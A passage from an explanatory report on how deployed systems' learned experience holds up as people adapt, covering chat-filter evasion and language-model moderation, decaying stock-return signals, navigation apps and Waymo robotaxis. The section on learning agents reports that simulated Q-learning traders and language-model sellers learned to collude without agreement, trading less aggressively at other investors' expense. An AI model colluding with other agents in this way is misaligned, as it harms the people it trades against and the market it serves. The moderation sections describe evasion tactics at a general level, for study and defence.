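However, most of these tricks are old. People have used misspellings and symbols in place of letters for decades, so the filter's failure to catch them doesn't show that what it had learned was out of date. Kaushik and colleagues think the main weakness is that the filter judges messages one at a time. A filter that reads whole conversations could catch many split messages. The lesson to check whole conversations should stay useful, because splitting a message differently wouldn't change the content of the whole conversation.

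Cost is an obstacle to running a slower, more capable model on every message, since Roblox handles billions a day. Kaushik and colleagues suggest saving such a model for users whose messages the filter has repeatedly blocked, because a small group of users accounted for most of the masked messages.

Kaushik and colleagues deliberately chose users with many blocked messages, so the study can't show how common evasion is. It also didn't measure whether tactics changed over time. Children often misspell words by accident, so not every odd spelling is an attempt to get past the filter.

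### Users who want to avoid mistakes

Many people disguise harmless posts because they fear that a filter will wrongly flag them. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) lists substitutes such as "unalive" for "dead" and "alphabet mafia" for the LGBTQ+ community. Their fear has some basis, since Meta estimates in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* that about one in ten of its removals was a mistake.

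Ordinary users and malicious ones can use the same terms. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2024) studied altered hashtags about eating disorders on TikTok. The most common one appeared 138 times, half of them alongside the hashtag for recovery. If TikTok blocked every altered tag, it would also cut off people looking for support.

When a platform wrongly removes harmless posts, ordinary users have a reason to disguise their posts, and more readers learn to understand the disguises. The disguises then become more useful to people with bad intentions and less reliable for identifying those people. A platform that makes fewer of these mistakes may therefore find real evasion easier to spot.

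### Giving the rules to a language model

To change what a traditional classifier does, a platform has to write new guidelines, have people label examples under them and retrain the model. Palla and colleagues note that relabelling old examples is often impractical, so the training data may mix decisions made under different versions of the rules. In the newer method, which they call policy-as-prompt, the platform gives a language model the written policy with each post and asks whether the post breaks it. When the policy changes, the platform edits the text, and the language model applies the new version to the next post.

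The same method works for new codes, because moderators who know what a code means can explain it to the model in a sentence. But somebody first has to notice the code and decide what to do about it. Suppose a platform takes 30 days to notice a new code, 10 days to agree on a rule and 20 days to label examples and retrain. Using a written prompt instead of retraining would save most of the last 20 days, but the code would still work for about 40 days.

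Moderation decisions can be difficult even when the facts are clear. A platform that learns of the link between pop stars and eating disorders still has to decide which related videos to restrict, and it can't determine how many innocent posts it should be willing to restrict by mistake just by collecting more data.

Edits can also have side effects. Palla and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini several versions of the same policy and had it classify 2,115 requests for music playlists. A version with different punctuation and a more concise version both averaged about 79% accuracy, but the model classified some requests differently under the two versions. A platform that edits its prompt should therefore check the new version on labelled examples, which brings back some of the work the method was supposed to save.

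*Case as Judge* (2026) proposes a way to avoid this sensitivity to wording. Its system compares each post with past cases and decides the outcome by a vote among the similar ones. Moderators can change the policy by relabeling the relevant cases, without changing the models. They still have to find those cases and agree on the new labels.

Applying some rules also takes more understanding than a definition provides. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested four general language models and four systems built for moderation on posts containing slurs that members of the targeted groups have reclaimed. The same word can express pride or contempt, depending on who uses it and how. Only the systems that take their policy from the prompt could be steered, and even in those, explicit definitions changed the justifications more than the decisions.

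### How accurate prompted models are

Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, compared prompted models with the system that the social network Bluesky used. They labelled 4,000 posts from 2025 themselves, following Bluesky's rules. The table shows results for the 1,000 of these that were chosen at random from everything on the platform. All the models received the full written policy.

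| System | Violating posts caught | Flags that were right | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky's own system | 12% | 100% | 0.22 |
| Gemini 3.5 | 67% | 55% | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 | 67% | 42% | 0.52 |
| Llama 4 | 83% | 30% | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 | 58% | 31% | 0.41 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 50% | 16% | 0.24 |

The best model caught over five times as many violations as Bluesky's system. Llama Guard, a version of Llama 4 trained to apply a fixed set of safety rules, did worse than Llama 4 even when given Bluesky's rules. This training seems to have made it harder to adapt.

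Adding the specific rules and exceptions for each label to the instructions roughly halved the number of posts the models flagged and improved F1 by up to 25%. Majumdar and colleagues also tried giving the models past decisions as examples. The best model did about as well this way, but at nearly three times the cost.

About 27 of the random posts (2.7%) broke the rules, so these percentages are rough. They also don't show how many mistakes a platform would make. The full dataset has 1.14 billion posts collected over about ten months, or 3.7 million a day. At the error rates in the table, Gemini 3.5 would wrongly flag around 55,000 posts a day. Bluesky's system caught far fewer violations but wrongly flagged no posts in this sample, and a platform might reasonably prefer that if it can't afford to have people check the flags.

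Majumdar and colleagues also looked at 1,000 posts that Bluesky had not flagged but that closely resembled ones it had. About 35% of them broke the rules, and the four main models caught 84 to 88% of those. Much of what Bluesky missed was therefore not especially well hidden. Majumdar and colleagues did not test how accuracy changes when the rules or users' tactics change, and they leave this as an open question.

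### Reading the platforms' own figures

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, publishes estimates of prevalence, the share of content views that go to posts breaking its rules. Prevalence is more informative than the number of removals because Meta estimates it by labeling the content in a sample of views, which can include posts that its filters missed. Meta (2026) reported under the EU's disinformation code that it acted against 692 million fake Facebook accounts in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth, yet its estimate of the share of fake accounts among daily users rose from 4% to 5%.

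Prevalence is still hard to interpret over time. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that violent and graphic content made up about 0.06% of views on Facebook before Meta loosened its rules and enforcement in January 2025. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* gives 0.20 to 0.21% for the second quarter of 2026. Taken at face value, these figures mean that prevalence more than tripled in about a year and a half.

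But the rise has several explanations. Part of it followed the change in policy. Meta attributes an increase in the third quarter of 2025 largely to new training and procedures for reviewers, which affected how they labelled the samples, and attributes the increase between the end of 2025 and the middle of 2026 to world events. We can't tell a real increase from a change in labelling using the published figures. In an earlier case, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* said that nudity on Instagram appeared to have increased only because measurement had improved.

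The most encouraging result in these reports is the fall in the prevalence of nudity on Facebook, from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta credits language models with closing gaps in enforcement. However, Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* had announced that AI tools would also help measure prevalence from the next reports onwards, so the method of measurement may have changed in the same period. If similar models both remove posts and label the samples, they may miss the same violations, which would make the estimates too low.

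Successful evasion can distort the figures in a similar way. A reviewer who doesn't recognise a coded message will label it harmless, so prevalence can look low while a new code is evading detection. When reviewers learn the code, measured prevalence may rise even if fewer people are seeing such posts. Meta's prevalence metric for bullying also excludes much coded abuse because, according to the bullying section of its *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, it counts only cases that are clear without a deeper understanding of context.

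A change in the rules can also change the figures even if what people see stays the same. If a platform stops banning a certain insult, posts containing it no longer count as violations. An outside count that used the same definition before and after would avoid this problem. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* describes a count of abusive comments aimed at US lawmakers, in which violent threats rose from 1,800 before Meta's policy change to 7,600 afterwards, and bullying comments rose from 15,700 to 39,900. These are totals, so part of the increase could come from people posting more comments overall. They are also compatible with Meta's claim that prevalence stayed about the same in most areas, because comments to lawmakers are a tiny share of what people see on its platforms.

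## Records of deployed systems in financial markets

A trading fund sees every day whether it made or lost money, while Meta can't easily tell whether its moderation is improving. The fund's experience still loses value, because a pattern that predicts share prices tends to stop being profitable once enough people trade on it.

### How traders use up a signal

Suppose a company's shares are priced at $100, and a fund's model works out from the news that they are worth $101. The price will reach $101 once everyone has understood the news. Each 1,000 shares bought raises the price by one cent, and for simplicity every buyer pays the new price. If the fund buys 50,000 shares, the price rises to $100.50 and the fund makes 50 cents a share, or $25,000. It would earn less by buying more, because it would pay the higher price on all its shares.

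Now suppose several funds have the same signal, and each buys the amount that earns it the most given what the others buy.

| Funds | Shares bought by each | New price | Profit per fund | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | $100.50 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| 4 | 20,000 | $100.80 | $4,000 | $16,000 |
| 9 | 10,000 | $100.90 | $1,000 | $9,000 |

If data and staff cost each fund $1,000 per trade, nine funds break even and a tenth would lose money. The model still reads the news correctly, but doing so earns almost no profit. As the Lucas critique would suggest, profits earned when nobody else used the signal are a poor guide to later profits. This is induced change but not quite adversarial adaptation, since the rivals profit from being right about the shares and don't need the fund to be wrong.

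### What happened to 97 published predictors

McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, measured this decay for 97 return predictors from 80 academic studies. A return predictor is a known fact about a company, such as its recent share price movement, that helps predict its share return the next month. For each predictor, they calculated the return from buying the fifth of shares with the highest predicted returns and selling short the fifth with the lowest. Selling short means selling borrowed shares, which makes money if the price falls. In the periods that the original studies covered, these trades earned 0.58% a month on average.

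On average, publication came 56 months after the original data ended. Returns were 26% lower than in the original data during that gap and 58% lower after publication.

The gap between the two dates helps to separate luck from informed trading. A pattern that was a fluke of the original data should vanish as soon as those data end, whether or not anyone has read about it. McLean and Pontiff therefore treat 26% as the most that luck could explain. Luck may explain less, because some investors read studies before publication and their trading would also have lowered returns. The other 32 percentage points are McLean and Pontiff's minimum estimate of the effect of investors learning from publications.

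Trading also became cheaper over these decades, which could have lowered returns even if the predictors had never been published. To allow for this, McLean and Pontiff compared each predictor with the others in the same month, and still found a fall of 53% after publication. Trading and short selling in the relevant shares also increased after publication. Returns fell less for predictors that relied on shares with high risk or trading costs, as we would expect if traders were causing the decline.

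*Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research* (2022) finds that predictors' returns were about 25% lower three years after the original data ended, 40% lower after five years and 50% lower after ten. Flukes should disappear within months rather than years, so the study attributes only about 12 of those 50 percentage points to luck. Newer predictors seem to lose more of their value. *Why and how systematic strategies decay* (2021) finds that, across 72 predictors, the loss after publication was five percentage points larger for each later year of publication. Traders may have become quicker to use new research, or researchers may have had to search harder for predictors and so published more flukes.

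Researchers disagree about whether publication causes predictors of stock returns to decay. *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* (2022) finds that predictors some economists explain as rewards for taking risk decayed at least as much as the others, though such rewards should last however many people know about them. Patterns found by mechanically searching data, without any theory, also kept about half of their original returns, nearly the same as published predictors. Investors may therefore have found many of the patterns without reading the journals.

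Returns have since fallen further. *What Useful Alphas?* (Chen and Welch, 2026) examined about 200 published predictors. The table shows the median monthly return before trading costs.

| | Through 2005 | After 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| All companies | 0.48% | 0.19% |
| Larger companies (top 90% of market value) | 0.26% | 0.07% |

Even low trading costs would wipe out a return of 0.07%, and the differences between predictors were hardly larger than chance would produce. Chen and Welch conclude that the patterns were real but that investors have largely eliminated them by trading on them. Luck explains some of the fall, because the earlier column includes the data in which researchers discovered the patterns. Chen and Welch note that more complex methods, such as combining predictors with machine learning, may still earn something.

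### Losing money together in August 2007

Funds that learn from the same data tend to buy the same shares, so one fund's problems can spread to the others. In the second week of August 2007, several computer-driven funds with excellent records suddenly lost money, although the wider market hardly moved on the first two days. By the following week, the press was reporting losses of 5 to 30% for the month.

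*What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) suggests that at least one large fund had to close its positions quickly, perhaps to cover losses on mortgages. Its sales lowered the prices of shares that similar funds owned, and closing its short positions raised the prices of shares those funds had bet against. Those funds then cut their own positions, which made the losses worse. On Friday, August 10, prices reversed much of these moves, but funds that had already cut their positions missed part of the recovery.

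The falling profits described above may have made the funds more fragile. Suppose a fund wants to earn 1% a month from a strategy that returns 0.5%. Ignoring interest, it has to borrow enough to invest two dollars for each dollar of its own. If competition halves the return, it has to invest four dollars for each of its own, and a 5% loss on its positions then costs it 20% of its own money instead of 10%.

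Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' records, so they simulated a simple strategy that buys yesterday's worst-performing shares and sells short the best. It lost heavily in that week of 2007 but showed no sign of stress in the turmoil of August 1998. Khandani and Lo (2011) later used individual transaction data to trace the trouble to two waves of selling, on August 1 and August 6. They add that firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell withdrew temporarily, starting on August 8.

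The quick recovery suggests that what the funds had learned about share prices was still true. Their models had not accounted for how many others were making the same trades. A fund that retrained on that week's prices could have dropped a strategy that still worked.

Crowding returned in 2026. From the pandemic to the end of 2025, stock pickers, computer-driven funds and multi-strategy funds never all lost more than 0.8% on the same day, according to Goldman Sachs figures reported in *Hedge Fund Stock Pickers Lost 2.9% in a Week* (2026). By mid-October 2026, this had happened three times that year. That October was the worst on record for an index of funds meant to be independent of the market, according to Institutional Investor's *Even Market-Neutral Funds Couldn't Escape the AI Slump in October*. Goldman's figures suggest that the funds owned shares in the same AI companies, but they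 don't show that the funds' models had learned the same signals.

### The adaptive markets hypothesis

The efficient markets hypothesis holds that prices immediately and rationally reflect all available information. *The Adaptive Markets Hypothesis* (Lo, 2004) proposed an evolutionary alternative in which investors are intelligent but make mistakes, and they learn, compete and sometimes go out of business. Under this hypothesis, a market's efficiency depends on who is trading in it and how recently conditions have changed.

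Old experience can become valuable again when competitors leave. In the example above, nine funds leave a 10-cent gap between the share's price and its value. If five of them close after a bad year, the gap widens to 20 cents and each remaining fund earns four times as much per trade.

Evidence against the hypothesis would include a well-known pattern that was cheap and safe to trade but stayed profitable for decades, or profits that did not recover after competitors left. Chen and Welch's figures for larger companies partly challenge the hypothesis, because they look more like a lasting rise in efficiency than a cycle. But an average over two decades could hide short recoveries.

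The hypothesis is hard to refute if its supporters can explain every vanished pattern as adaptation and every revived one as a change in conditions. For a fair test, they would have to measure how much money was following a strategy and predict its returns in advance.

### Trading on a language model's reading of the news

In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) asked GPT-4 whether headlines about 4,123 US companies were good or bad for their share prices. The headlines came from October 2021 to May 2024, after the model's training data ended. Buying shares with good overnight news and selling short those with bad news earned 0.34% a day, before trading costs.

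In a 2025 revision, they report that the strategy's Sharpe ratio, roughly its average return divided by how much its returns vary, fell from 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021 to 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in early 2024. They call this "suggestive evidence" that markets became more efficient as investors adopted language models. But the largest drop was between 2021 and 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of November 2022. Few investors can have used it in 2022, so chance or another cause probably explains that drop.

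Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, ran a stricter test on companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms. They trained a model on news and returns from 2024 and 2025, and fixed their analysis before unlocking the results for January to July 2026. The correlation between the model's forecasts and the day's price moves was 0.065 in the last quarter of 2025 and 0.020 in the locked period, and the latter figure could be due to chance. None of the planned strategies held up after allowing for trading costs and the number of strategies tried.

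They also tested three commercial models on news available shortly before the market opened. The models' forecasts had a correlation of 0.074 to 0.077 with the price move between the previous close and the opening, but almost none with the move after the opening. The forecasts captured some of the news's effect on prices, but the opening price already reflected it.

These results don't establish that profits fell between 2024 and 2026. Dehkordi and colleagues did not test small companies, whose prices Lopez-Lira and Tang found were slowest to react. The drop from 0.065 to 0.020 could also mean that traders had adapted, that the model had become outdated or that the earlier result was partly luck.

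In *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026), chatbots asked simple questions, such as which shares to buy, did not reliably beat the market. More structured prompts produced better picks. If that advantage is real, it may not last, because prompts are easy to copy.

### Models that have already seen the outcome

A back-test calculates what a strategy would have earned in the past. Suppose a model's training data include reports that a company's drug failed in 2024. In a back-test that uses an earlier headline about the drug, the model may seem to predict the failure when its answer comes from those reports.

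Researchers often hide company names to prevent this, but it doesn't work well. Dehkordi and colleagues removed names, people, dates and price moves from the news, then asked models to pick the right company out of four in the same sector. The commercial models succeeded in 62 to 74% of cases, compared with a baseline of 28%. All the models came out after the test period ended, so they may have known what happened next. But remembering the outcomes should have raised their scores, so it probably doesn't explain why they failed to predict moves after the opening.

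Larger models also memorise more. *The Information Content of News Embeddings* (2026) warns that memorisation may explain some of the gains that other researchers attribute to model size, though some of those researchers think the problem is minor for their methods.

A model's memory of its training data can also make a trading strategy appear to decay. The strategy may do very well in a back-test covering the training period, then much worse on later news. Someone who saw only the falling returns might conclude that the market had adapted to the strategy, when the model had never been able to predict prices.

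### Learning agents that hold back

The nine funds in the example would earn more if they traded as a single fund. Together they would buy 50,000 shares and make $25,000 instead of $9,000, and the price would stop at $100.50. But each fund could then gain by secretly buying more, so we might expect the funds to need an agreement to limit their buying.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated traders that had private information about an asset's value and could not communicate. The traders used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of what each action earns in each situation and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. They learned to collude without an agreement, trading less aggressively than they would have under competition, which raised their profits and made prices less accurate.

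This happened in two ways. When prices revealed a lot about what others were doing, the algorithms avoided trading aggressively as long as prices moved moderately. After a large move, which suggested that someone had traded aggressively, they all did so for a while, and this made it unprofitable to be the first. When random trading hid what others were doing, bad luck led algorithms to underestimate how profitable aggressive trading was. They then rarely tried it again, so they never corrected the mistake.

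Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that there can be no collusion without an agreement. This objection is mainly about the word "collusion", since prices would be just as inaccurate whatever the behaviour was called. A more serious doubt is whether the behaviour would persist outside a simulation. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) describes a dispute over whether pricing algorithms learn to punish each other, and cites evidence that language-model agents collude less when they differ from one another.

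In simulated auctions described in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), language-model sellers colluded more when they could send each other messages. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) notes that few studies have observed agents trading together in a live market. If real trading agents held back from competing with each other, their signals would stay profitable for longer, at other investors' expense.

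### When expired experience is a gain

Criminals can steal more when a fraud detector's lessons go out of date, but when a trading signal stops working because other funds have learned it, prices get closer to what shares are worth. In the example, someone who has to sell a share gets $100.90 if nine funds are competing and $100.50 if only one has the signal. More accurate prices also help investors direct money to companies that will use it well. But not all of the money funds spend competing with each other benefits society. For example, a fund may pay a great deal to trade on news one second before its rivals. Competition can also distort prices, as in August 2007, when crowded trades pushed them away from their usual levels for days.

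Trading profits are a poor measure of how fast AI is improving because they depend on how much better a fund is than its rivals. If everyone's models improve equally, profits can fall while all the models get better at reading the news. Each fund would still have to keep spending money to find signals that others don't have, even if everything it had already learned stayed true.

Only lessons that became false would be evidence of a speed limit on the technology. For example, a model might misjudge what news means for a company after interest rates change. Researchers could look for this by repeating Dehkordi and colleagues' comparison over several years with the same model. If its forecasts stopped matching the price moves before the opening, what the model had learned would probably be out of date. If they still matched those moves but no longer predicted what happened after the opening,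 opening prices would already reflect the information in the forecasts.

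## Records of deployed systems in road traffic

Thousands of drivers who take the same shortcut fill it with cars, much as several funds that act on the same signal use up its profit. Almost all of these drivers, and most people who share the road with a driverless taxi, change their behaviour for their own convenience and don't want the system to fail. Traffic is therefore a test of how long deployment experience keeps its value when people respond to a system without trying to defeat it.

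### How a shortcut can slow everyone down

Traffic is in user equilibrium when no driver could arrive sooner by switching routes. Drivers who each look for the fastest route tend towards this state, but it isn't always good for them as a group. In 1968 the mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that adding a road can make every journey take longer.

Suppose 4,000 people drive to the same city centre every morning by one of two routes. Each route has a narrow bridge, which takes one minute to cross for every 100 cars that use it, and a wide road, which always takes 45 minutes. The northern route starts with its bridge, and the southern route ends with its bridge. Drivers split evenly, so each bridge takes 20 minutes and each trip takes 65.

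A short residential street leads from the end of the northern bridge to the start of the southern one. Drivers who use it cross both bridges but avoid both wide roads. Hardly anyone knows about it until a navigation app starts to recommend it. The table assumes that the street itself adds no time and that drivers without the app keep splitting evenly between the old routes.

| Drivers using the app | Trip with the app | Trip without it | Average trip |
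|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 65 min | 65 min |
| 12.5% | 45 min | 67.5 min | 64.7 min |
| 25% | 50 min | 70 min | 65 min |
| 50% | 60 min | 75 min | 67.5 min |
| 100% | 80 min | – | 80 min |

The app gives each driver the right advice at every stage. Even at full adoption, a driver who went back to an old route would need 85 minutes. But every trip now takes 15 minutes longer than it did before the app started using the street.

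The first users' trips of about 40 minutes poorly predict later users' trips, so the app has to relearn how long the shortcut takes. If the roads and the number of drivers stay the same, it has to relearn this only once. A forecast of 80 minutes is then performatively stable, though the result is far from the best for drivers.

### Simulated navigation apps

*Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design of Mobility Management* (2017) simulated a freeway with local roads as alternatives. As more drivers used an app, traffic moved to the local roads until it reached equilibrium at about 17% app use, when travel times on the freeway and local roads were equal.

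In *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) used GPS records of real trips to simulate the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome. They requested routes from services such as Google Maps and TomTom, then varied the share of cars that followed those routes from 0 to 100%. The other cars took roughly the fastest route, with some random error.

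In heavy traffic, the apps cut carbon dioxide emissions at first, but for most services the benefit faded once 60 to 80% of cars followed the advice. In Rome, full adoption of four of the services raised emissions 0.5 to 9% above the level without any app. This resembles Braess's example. In Milan, however, Google Maps and TomTom's services kept reducing emissions up to full adoption, by 19 to 22%. Cornacchia and colleagues also cite a Google simulation of Salt Lake City, in which the company's routing reduced average travel time by 6.5%.

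Cornacchia and colleagues requested routes for future dates, so the apps based them on typical traffic instead of live conditions. The simulated apps therefore never reacted to jams their own advice had caused, and the results don't show whether traffic would settle if they did.

Live route advice could make traffic swing back and forth, with larger swings as more drivers use it, as in the earlier example of an app that predicts jams. Suppose 1,000 drivers choose between two identical roads, and an app sends all its users to whichever road was faster ten minutes ago. If 10% of drivers use the app, one road carries 550 cars and the other 450, and then they swap. If everyone uses it, all 1,000 cars switch roads every ten minutes. The app could prevent this by dividing its users between the roads. *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (2023) describes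 theoretical research on when traffic guided by apps converges to equilibrium.

Experiments on real roads would be better evidence, but they are difficult to run. Cornacchia and colleagues point out that an app company can't observe cars that don't use its app, that traffic conditions never repeat exactly, and that a test across a whole city would need drivers' consent.

### Residents and cities respond

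*Traffic jam by GPS* (Schade, Savino and colleagues, 2024) collected 90 news reports from 2010 to 2023 about local problems that navigation apps had caused. In 59 of them, apps had diverted traffic onto residential roads or shortcuts. Another common complaint was lorries on roads too narrow for them. In a 2016 report from three US states, roadworks led the app Waze to send drivers along informal shortcuts, which then became permanent routes.

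In the Italian simulations, by contrast, the apps moved traffic towards main roads. Both findings could be right, because side streets are most attractive when main roads are jammed, and the simulated apps couldn't detect jams. A few hundred extra cars on a quiet street also make a great deal of difference there while barely changing a city's totals, and newspapers rarely report on streets that have become quieter.

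Cities have closed streets, banned turns and lowered speed limits. Schade and colleagues found that most of these measures succeeded, while residents' own attempts usually did not. But Savino told the Swiss National Science Foundation, in *Preventing GPS-caused traffic chaos*, that cars may disappear from one neighbourhood only to "reappear in the next".

The number of reports peaked at 14 in 2018 and fell to one in 2023. Traffic may have settled, or journalists may have lost interest. Either way, an app's developers can easily find out about a closed street, because the city has good reason to announce it.

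### Why pedestrians might exploit cautious cars

Pedestrians may have a reason to behave differently around an automated car that always stops for them. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) analyses this as a game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to give way but both want to avoid a crash. Pedestrians usually wait for human drivers because a driver might be distracted, drunk or unwilling to stop.

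A pedestrian who would accept a one-in-a-million risk of injury to save a ten-second wait would not step out if one human driver in a thousand failed to stop, but would if an automated car failed to stop only once in a billion times. Millard-Ball thinks such cars could encourage neighbourhoods designed around walking, but that delays caused by pedestrians stepping out could slow the cars' adoption, according to UC Santa Cruz, his university at the time. In a 2016 article, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, he imagined Manhattan and San Francisco gridlocked in 2050.

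The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell* notes that the argument requires pedestrians to know which cars are automated. Today's driverless taxis are easy to recognise by their roof sensors, but an automated car that looked ordinary would be harder to exploit.

If Millard-Ball is right, cars that learned how pedestrians behave around human drivers would have to relearn it. They would need to do so only once, because pedestrians can't do more than step out whenever they like. Trips would stay slower, though, for as long as the cars always gave way.

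### How people behave around robotaxis

In an experiment described in *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians*, people crossed more readily in front of automated cars that they expected to stop than in front of human-driven cars that seemed riskier. One participant reported crossing before the automated car signalled that it was slowing down. Drivers may also take advantage of automated cars. In *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), an interview study in China, a passenger said that other cars "dare to cut in front" because the robotaxi doesn't compete for its lane.

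Some delays happen without anyone exploiting the car. The University of Copenhagen (2023) describes a study of 18 hours of video in which self-driving cars misread other road users. A car that hesitates because it can't tell whether someone is about to cross would hesitate even if that person had never seen a robotaxi.

People also obstruct self-driving cars deliberately. Underscore SF's *Recent Waymo Prank, Slew of Human-Like Errors Show Cracks in Self-Driving Future* reports a prank in San Francisco involving about fifty robotaxis belonging to Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In one, an SUV cut off a Waymo and then backed into it twice, apparently on purpose.

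Far more often, other drivers seem to have hit a Waymo by accident. In 48 of the 78 crashes, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. When Waymo's cars made mistakes, they were mostly too cautious, and some drivers may not expect a car to stop where a human wouldn't. If drivers were getting used to this, we would expect these crashes to become rarer. From Waymo's totals, we calculate that front-to-rear crashes with injuries happened 0.33 times per million miles through 2025 and 0.31 times in the first half of 2026, which is practically no change.

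### Making the cars more assertive

In The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), Waymo's Chris Ludwick said the company was trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary for expanding in San Francisco because the city gets so busy, and that overly passive cars become disruptive. One pedestrian was surprised when a Waymo began accelerating as soon as he passed in front of it.

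We would expect a company to do this if people were exploiting its cars, but Ludwick doesn't mention exploitation as a reason. A timid car can hold up a busy street even if everybody treats it politely.

Critics worried about safety. In *Waymo Has Been Reprogramming Its Robotaxis to Drive More Aggressively*, Wilkins called the change bizarre for a company known for its safety record. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists, as well as disruption to emergency services. Crash statistics don't include close calls, and without a rate from before the change, we can't tell whether assertive driving made close calls more common.

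### Safety from one year to the next

Waymo publishes running totals of crashes on surface streets, which exclude freeways. We can estimate crash rates for the first half of 2026 by subtracting the totals through December 2025 from the totals through June 2026. The table gives crashes per million miles, regardless of fault.

| City | Injury crashes, through 2025 | Injury crashes, early 2026 | Airbag crashes, through 2025 | Airbag crashes, early 2026 |
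|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| San Francisco | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Los Angeles | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Austin | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| All four | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

Injury crashes became somewhat rarer and airbag crashes somewhat more common, but chance could easily explain both changes. The 2026 figures for the four cities are based on 54 injury crashes and 30 airbag crashes in 92 million miles. They are valid only if Waymo didn't revise its earlier counts. In San Francisco, there is no sign that more assertive driving led to more injuries.

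Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers has also lasted. Semafor's *Waymo's driverless vehicles outperform humans on safety* (2025) reported 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians over the first 56.7 million miles. By June 2026 the figure was 93% over 271.3 million miles. Most of those miles were driven after the first 56.7 million, so a large decline would have noticeably lowered the figure.

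This is good evidence that Waymo's safety has not decayed. It doesn't show that what Waymo learned earlier still holds, because Waymo kept updating its software. It also doesn't test Millard-Ball's argument, since a car that stops for every pedestrian who steps out loses time without injuring anyone.

### New cities, new roads and rare events

A robotaxi that has trouble in a new city may be facing conditions it never learned about, even if everything it learned elsewhere is still true. Atlanta is the newest city for which Waymo publishes crash rates. In its first 8.6 million miles there, Waymo had 0.81 injury crashes per million miles, within the range of its rates in older cities and 87% below the rate for human drivers. This rate is based on only about seven crashes, but it suggests that much of what Waymo learned elsewhere carried over.

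Waymo has also expanded quickly. It opened to selected riders in Dallas and Houston in February 2026 and to everyone in August. Waymo reports results only for cities where it has driven enough miles for a statistical comparison, so we don't yet know how safe it is in the newest ones.

The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars, now in 15 US cities, keep meeting situations they aren't prepared for. Not all of these situations arise in new places. *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* (Small, 2026) describes how Waymos blocked intersections in San Francisco after the Fourth of July fireworks, and at least two drove over exploding fireworks. Waymo had already driven over 80 million miles in the area, but the holiday comes only once a year, and a larger fleet can cause jams that a small one couldn't.

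Freeways have been harder for Waymo. *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways* describes how the company extended its service to freeways in California and Arizona in late 2025. Potter reports in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* that on November 6, 2026, a Waymo car tried to get past police who were holding back traffic while they cleared debris. California then banned Waymo from freeways after several incidents, Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. Waymo suspended freeway driving nationwide and recalled its cars for a software update to deal with closed lanes and intersections where people direct traffic by hand.

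Police held back traffic in this way long before robotaxis existed, so Waymo's cars lacked a lesson that had always been available. If the update works, it can fix the problem for the whole fleet, and the lesson should last. The ban shows that a missing lesson can still delay adoption.

### Whether traffic settles

Changes in traffic seem more likely to settle than to continue indefinitely. Fraudsters gain by surprising a bank, but a pedestrian who steps into the road wants the car to expect it, and drivers who use a navigation app gain nothing by making its forecasts wrong. New roads, growing fleets and software updates will bring further changes, and each more assertive version of a robotaxi may give pedestrians something new to learn, but none of this requires people to keep inventing ways to beat the system.

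The evidence for this is indirect, because nobody seems to have published the most useful measurements. For navigation apps, we would need to know how forecast errors change as more drivers follow the advice, and how traffic changes on neighbouring streets after a city closes one. For robotaxis, we would need to know how often pedestrians step out and drivers cut in on the same streets each year, and how much time the cars lose as a result. We would also need figures for human-driven cars on those streets, to tell whether people were adapting to robotaxis or becoming less careful in general.

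Waymo also doesn't separate its crash rates by software version. It says that dividing the miles into smaller groups would make the comparisons less reliable, but that more mileage will make it possible to study shorter periods. Waymo could also test an old version on new recordings, much as researchers test old malware detectors on new files. If software from 2024 predicted pedestrians' movements in 2026 as accurately as it did in 2024, what it had learned about pedestrians would still apply.

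## Comparisons of AI and human experts when conditions change

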